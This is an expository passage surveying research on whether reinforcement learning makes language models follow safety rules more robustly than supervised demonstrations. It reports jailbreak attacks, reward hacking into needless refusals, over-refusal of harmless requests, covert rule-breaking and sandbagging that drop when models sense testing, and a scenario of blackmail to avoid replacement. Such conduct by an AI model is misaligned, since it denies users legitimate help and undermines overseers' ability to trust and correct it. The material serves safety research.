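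Preparing the judge for the model's mistakes looks more promising than relying on SFT to prevent them. Shi and colleagues trained their judge on the kinds of faulty responses they expected, and saw no reward hacking as they increased the share of RL within a moderate range. Moonshot keeps updating K2's critic, and DR Tulu's scoring criteria change with the model's answers, so both recipes can adapt their scoring to habits that appear only after RL has begun.

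## Whether reinforcement learning adds robustness that demonstrations lack

The argument that RL should make a model follow its rules more robustly has three premises. Demonstrations cover only some of the situations a model will meet. RL trains the model on its own answers, so it learns from its own mistakes. And the reward depends on whether an answer follows the rule, not on how closely it resembles an approved answer. If all three are true, a model trained by RL should keep following a rule in situations where a model trained only on demonstrations would break it.

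Suppose every demonstration about stealing wallets shows the model refusing a plain request for help, and an attacker writes the same request as a line for a character in a novel. The model may help, because no demonstration looked like that. Reinforcement learning would correct the mistake if the developer's prompts included such stories, but the developer could also write demonstrations for those prompts. A fair test therefore has to use the same prompts for both methods. It also has to give them similar computing power and the same information about which answers are good, and score the models with something other than the judge used in training. Few experiments meet all of these conditions.

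### How much demonstrations leave uncovered

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" is the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, who tested general skills, not safety. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that accepts text and images, on two tasks and then tested it under changed rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values into an equation equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave its moves as compass directions in training and as left or right turns in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

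Every model began with some SFT and then received either more SFT or RL with a verifier. The table shows the percentage of correct answers under the changed rule, or of correct steps for navigation.

| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown as an image | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
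| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% probably doesn't mean that the model lost the ability to navigate. A model that kept giving compass directions when the prompt required left and right would score about as badly.

RL's gains were modest, at 3 to 3.5 points on cards and 9 to 11 in navigation. Most of the gap between the methods comes from the damage done by further SFT. RL also had extra help, because the verifier gave written feedback on each attempt and the model could try again. Allowing more attempts improved generalization, so part of RL's advantage may come from practice at revising answers. Chu and colleagues still needed to start with SFT to make the model's output format stable enough for RL to work.

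*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of SFT's failure to training prompts that never change. If a jack is worth 10 in every example, the model can get every answer right without using the rule in the prompt. Varying the instructions during SFT removed this shortcut, and the models then handled instructions they had not seen. Adding chains of thought to the demonstrations helped with harder problems, such as five-card games and larger grids in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on the paper's benchmarks.

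The amount of data also matters. GRPO with groups of 16 trains on 16 answers each time it visits a question, whereas an SFT dataset may contain only one per question. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) finds that SFT can generalize better than RL when it has the same budget of sampled answers and the data is mixed carefully. The paper links this to wider coverage of uncommon ways of solving a problem. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) filters SFT data to narrow the gap for models that handle both images and text. The first premise is therefore true of many SFT datasets, but not inherent to the method.

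Safety demonstrations can also change how a model answers requests they don't contain. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, took models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers and fine-tuned them on just 1,000 harmful requests, each answered with reasoning that cites a written policy. The 8B model's share of safe answers to a set of adversarial prompts rose from 53% to 93%, while its average on reasoning benchmarks fell by about one point. Because all 1,000 requests were harmful, part of the gain may be a greater readiness to refuse.

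A demonstration can also teach a procedure that works on unfamiliar requests. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a short summary of their intended answer in their reasoning, then check it against safety policies before replying. They call this "Answer-Then-Check". Drafting an answer usually reveals the harm in a request disguised to look innocent.

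The method needed few examples. Cao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. Its average safety score was 0.49 before training, 0.89 after SFT on 500 examples and 0.94 after SFT on all 80,426. SFT on a set of 262,000 examples without the checking procedure reached 0.74. Models trained on more kinds of jailbreak were better at resisting two kinds that the training data did not include.

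Some models also gain more from demonstrations than others. Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned small models on safety reasoning written by larger ones, as in deliberative alignment, and then tested them against an attacker that adapted its request over several turns. The training cut the attacker's success rate from 68% to 18% for a 7B model, but only from 88% to 68% for a 1B model.

### Practice on the model's own mistakes

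The second premise is harder to test because RL usually adds new data as well as practice. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a matched comparison. Its recipe, TARS, first gives Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a light round of SFT on about 3,600 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to harmful requests. It then trains the model with GRPO on a mix of 2,000 harmful and harmless prompts, with eight samples per prompt.

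Kim and colleagues compared TARS with three alternatives that used the same prompts and matched compute. The first replaced RL with more SFT, using eight R1 responses per prompt to match the number of samples in RL. The second used a form of DPO on pairs ranked by TARS's reward. The third kept RL but removed the reasoning from both stages. Because a model can always appear safer by refusing more, they trained each version on five prompt mixtures, ranging from 10% to 90% harmful.

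TARS gave the best combination of resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. RL without reasoning also did better overall than SFT with reasoning, so RL's advantage did not depend on the chain of thought. Training on a larger share of harmful prompts made the TARS models safer and more likely to refuse, but had little effect on the SFT and DPO models.

The size of the difference depended on the attack. In one test, another model kept rewording the harmful request. When the reasoning was properly completed, 94% of the TARS model's responses were safe, compared with 73% of the SFT model's. In a second test, an attacker with access to the model's weights searched for text that would derail its reasoning. This broke the reasoning format in 31% of the TARS model's responses and 8% of the SFT model's. The TARS model was still safer, both when the format stayed intact (93% against 83%) and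 when it broke (84% against 79%). Under this second attack, SFT with reasoning was safer than RL without reasoning, the reverse of the overall result.

The comparison between SFT and RL matches prompts and compute well, and the test used a different safety classifier from the one that supplied the reward. But the two methods did not have the same information. RL had a score that separated safe answers from unsafe ones. The SFT model imitated R1, which answered most jailbreak prompts unsafely in DeepSeek's own tests, and the description of this run mentions no safety filter. A fairer comparison would use SFT on only the R1 responses that the safety scorer approved. The DPO result partly addresses this problem, because DPO used the reward's rankings and still did worse than TARS.

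Jin and colleagues also compared the methods, on two 8B models, as part of their work on rules and cases. Their RL stage used 500 harmful requests, with a reward of −1 for complying, 0 for a bare refusal, and 1 for a refusal preceded by any reasoning. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on the StrongREJECT benchmark, for two kinds of attack. Lower is better, and the results for the trained models are averages of three runs.

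| Model | Attack | Before training | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Repeated rewording | 44.4 | 30.5 | 37.8 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Persuasion under a false pretext | 19.4 | 12.2 | 13.7 | 8.1 |
| Deepthought-8B | Repeated rewording | 84.0 | 78.6 | 81.1 | 76.2 |
| Deepthought-8B | Persuasion under a false pretext | 48.7 | 31.1 | 35.1 | 23.0 |

RL did best in every row without making the model refuse everything. Llama-3 answered 89.1% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests after RL, compared with 88.0% before training and 85.2% after SFT. However, RL was still not a good defence, because attacks that repeatedly reworded a request succeeded against Deepthought about three times in four.

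The SFT runs were at a disadvantage here too, because some of their demonstrations were flawed. Jin and colleagues found bare refusals among them, and even some answers that complied with harmful requests. SFT taught the model to copy these, while RL penalized compliance and gave bare refusals no reward.

The content of the demonstrations mattered almost as much as the choice between SFT and RL. When Jin and colleagues replaced detailed rules with a short principle and example cases, the success rate of repeated rewording against Llama-3 after SFT fell from 38.0% to 30.5%. Switching from SFT to RL lowered it by another 10 points. On Deepthought, SFT on only direct refusals resisted both attacks better than SFT on either kind of reasoning, but the resulting model also refused many harmless requests.

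Training a model on its own mistakes does not entirely remove its earlier behavior. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt from their fine-tuned models. For many prompts where a single sample had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe, so the models could respond safely to these prompts but did not do so reliably.

Pathmanathan and Huang then compared each response's internal representation in the fine-tuned model with its representation in the model before safety training. The two representations tended to be more similar for unsafe responses. Choosing the response with the least similar representations from the eight lowered the average attack success rate by 28% to 35% on three safety tests. After a further stage of GRPO, the same selection method still lowered it by 22% to 48%. If RL had taught the models to follow the rule reliably, few unsafe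 responses would have been left for this method to remove.

They attribute this to unsafe behaviour that survives from the original model, though similarity alone does not prove where a response came from. Meta's Llama Guard classifier filtered the demonstrations, supplied the RL reward and scored the results. If it consistently missed some kind of harm, all three stages would miss it.

The second premise also affects the cold start, because RL can only learn from mistakes if the model's samples differ. Kim and colleagues tried a heavier round of SFT, with twice as many passes and a higher learning rate. The model reproduced R1's reasoning more confidently, but after RL it balanced safety and helpfulness less well than the lighter version. They credit the lighter version's more varied answers, which gave RL more to explore. How well a model imitates its demonstrations is therefore a poor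 guide to how well it will do after RL, as Meta also found when it made SFT lighter for Llama 4.

### What the reward measures

Contrary to the third premise, the reward in practice follows a scorer's reading of the rule rather than the rule itself. This leaves room for reward hacking. In early runs, Kim and colleagues used only harmful prompts and a safety reward. The reward soon reached its maximum, responses became much shorter, and the model began refusing harmless requests. A refusal, a blank answer and a remark that cocktails are sweet all count as safe replies to a question about making a Molotov cocktail.

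To keep the model from taking the easy shortcut of refusing, TARS added harmless prompts with a separate reward for helpfulness. Some of these prompts sounded dangerous, and including them reduced needless refusals without making the model less safe. TARS's good results therefore depended on this choice of prompts and rewards as well as on RL.

Jin and colleagues avoided a collapse without using any harmless prompts, by giving bare refusals no reward and keeping the model close to its starting point. Their reward for reasoning checked only that some reasoning was present, because they found that a model that reasoned before refusing generally reasoned sensibly. The models became more robust even though this reward measured a surface feature. A reward can work without checking the whole rule if the behaviour it checks usually comes with the behaviour the developer wants.

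Cao and colleagues also trained an RL version of Answer-Then-Check. Llama Guard rewarded safe drafts and safe final answers, and another model checked whether harmless requests got an answer. Because Llama Guard was also an evaluator, the researchers added two evaluators that were not used in the reward. The table gives average safety scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct across plain harmful requests and seven jailbreak settings, where 100 is safest.

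| Evaluator | Before training | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, also used for the RL reward | 50.1 | 90.5 | 99.3 |
| StrongREJECT evaluator | 58.3 | 91.6 | 98.3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 65.3 | 95.8 | 99.6 |

SFT accounts for most of the improvement. The RL version's lead over SFT is largest on Llama Guard, as one would expect if the model had partly overfit to that evaluator. But on the other two evaluators, the RL version closes 80% to 91% of the gap between SFT and a perfect score, so most of its advantage looks real.

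The demonstrations paired harmful requests with deliberately unsafe drafts so that the model could practise catching them, whereas RL rewarded safe drafts. Some of RL's advantage could therefore come from the change in drafts, and SFT on safe drafts might have produced part of the same gain.

RL also seems to have taught the models to treat the style of a jailbreak as evidence of harm, even in harmless requests. On harmless requests written in that style, the share that Qwen2.5-7B answered fell from 98.4% after SFT to 88.8% after RL, and the Llama model's share fell from 99.2% to 96.0%. On a different set of harmless requests, which resemble harmful ones, Qwen2.5-7B's share rose from 88.7% to 99.7%.

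A reward based on correct labels should follow the rule more closely. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used one to train a guard model, which classifies other models' inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe. They started RL from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with no cold start. The prompt lists the safety policies and asks for reasoning before the verdict. They trained on about 10,000 public examples and rewarded verdicts that matched the label, with a smaller separate reward for the right format.

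Compared with prompting alone, RL raised accuracy from 82.9% to 91.4% on one set of responses and from 69.3% to 81.4% on another. But these tests came from the same collections as the training examples, so they provide little evidence about performance on unfamiliar cases.

Zheng and colleagues tested RSafe and Llama Guard on WildGuardTest, which was outside the training data. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged items that were harmful with the share of harmful items that the guard flagged. RSafe scored higher than Llama Guard on adversarial prompts (0.668 to 0.609) but slightly lower on plain prompts (0.845 to 0.872). When the researchers put WildGuardTest's own list of policies into RSafe's prompt, its scores rose to 0.717 on adversarial prompts and 0.899 on plain ones without further training.

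RSafe can therefore apply a list of rules it did not train on, which roughly fits the argument for RL. But Zheng and colleagues give no WildGuardTest scores for the same model before RL, or for one trained on the same 10,000 labels with SFT. The original model may already have had this ability. Classifying a request is also easier than answering one, because a guard model doesn't have to write a reply that is both safe and helpful.

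### Safety when the reward ignores it

Much RL has no safety reward at all. In the experiments of Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, RL on mathematics and code left models about as safe as before, while SFT made them more harmful. They support this with a theoretical result. Let $g$ be the probability that a given line of reasoning leads to a correct answer, and $s$ the probability that it leads to a safe one. As in the derivation of DPO, RL with a drift penalty ideally multiplies each line's original probability by $w = e^{g/\beta}$ and rescales. The average safety then changes by

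$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

with the covariance and the average taken over the starting model's responses. If safety and success are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same.

Suppose half of a model's lines of reasoning succeed and half fail, with $\beta = 1$. RL raises the successful half's share to about 73%. If both halves are safe 90% of the time, average safety stays at 90%. If the successful lines are safe only 80% of the time and the failing ones are always safe, average safety falls from 90% to about 85%.

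The theory assumes that RL finds the best solution for each prompt separately. But mathematics training includes no harmful requests, so it can affect safety only by changing the parameters that all prompts share. The formula leaves out this effect, so the experiments are more important evidence than the theory.

Across five sets of harmful instructions, RL lowered the rate of harmful answers by an average of 3 points, while SFT raised it by 25. The comparison is not fully even, because Cho and colleagues took the SFT models from other research groups, which had trained them on different data. The RL average also includes versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to 63% of the prompts in the largest test set before RL. RL made that model less harmful, which helped lower the average.

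A closer comparison uses only models that started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On the largest test set (1,000 prompts), the original model gave harmful answers 9.9% of the time. The rate was 15.7% after RL on mathematics, and 27.5% and 50.3% for the two SFT models. On the four smaller sets, RL changed the rate by no more than 2.5 percentage points. RL with a verifier reduced this model's safety, but far less than SFT did.

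The decline in Tulu 3's safety scores is consistent with this, because most of it came from DPO and not from RL with verifiers. Rewards for correct answers thus seem to leave safety roughly unchanged, with small losses in some models and small gains in others. These results support a weaker claim than the three premises are meant to establish, because preserving what a model already does is much less than making it more robust.

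### Covert behaviour and broader alignment

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, used deliberative alignment to try to make models less deceptive, a broader goal than teaching them to refuse harmful requests. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, they trained o3 and o4-mini on a specification against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming. In a wide range of tests unlike the training data, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

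The drop is large, but it may overstate how much the models' behavior would change outside tests. The models' reasoning often showed that they knew they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely. A model could therefore look more honest partly because it had become better at noticing when it was being tested. The result also reflects the combined effect of SFT and RL, so it can't show which stage was responsible.

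OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tests a different way to influence such behaviour before RL, using a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose to behave well, and another on the same number about AI systems that choose to behave badly. The documents included invented news articles, papers and film plots. A third copy skipped this stage, known as midtraining. All three then went through SFT and RL with verifiers on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

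On multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the documents, the copies ranked as expected, with the first behaving best and the second worst. In conversations, the first two copies scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the third. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good ones. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly when they acted as agents, for instance on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating.

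RL had more influence than the documents on these less familiar tests. Scores on all but one of the conversation tests improved as RL went on, even though RL rewarded only correct answers. The exception was a scenario in which the model has a strong reason to blackmail someone who plans to replace it. In that scenario, the copy trained on good examples behaved better than the one trained on bad examples, so the documents may have helped where RL did not.

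The midtraining study is only indirect evidence about demonstrations. A model that trains on stories about honest AI systems learns to write such stories, whereas an SFT demonstration shows it how to answer a user. OpenAI suggests that future midtraining experiments could instead use demonstrations of aligned behaviour and of reasoning about a specification. It also warns that midtraining may make models better at recognizing tests rather than better behaved, which the study did not control for. The same doubt applies to the improvement during RL, since a model that reasons more carefully may also be more likely to notice that it is being tested.
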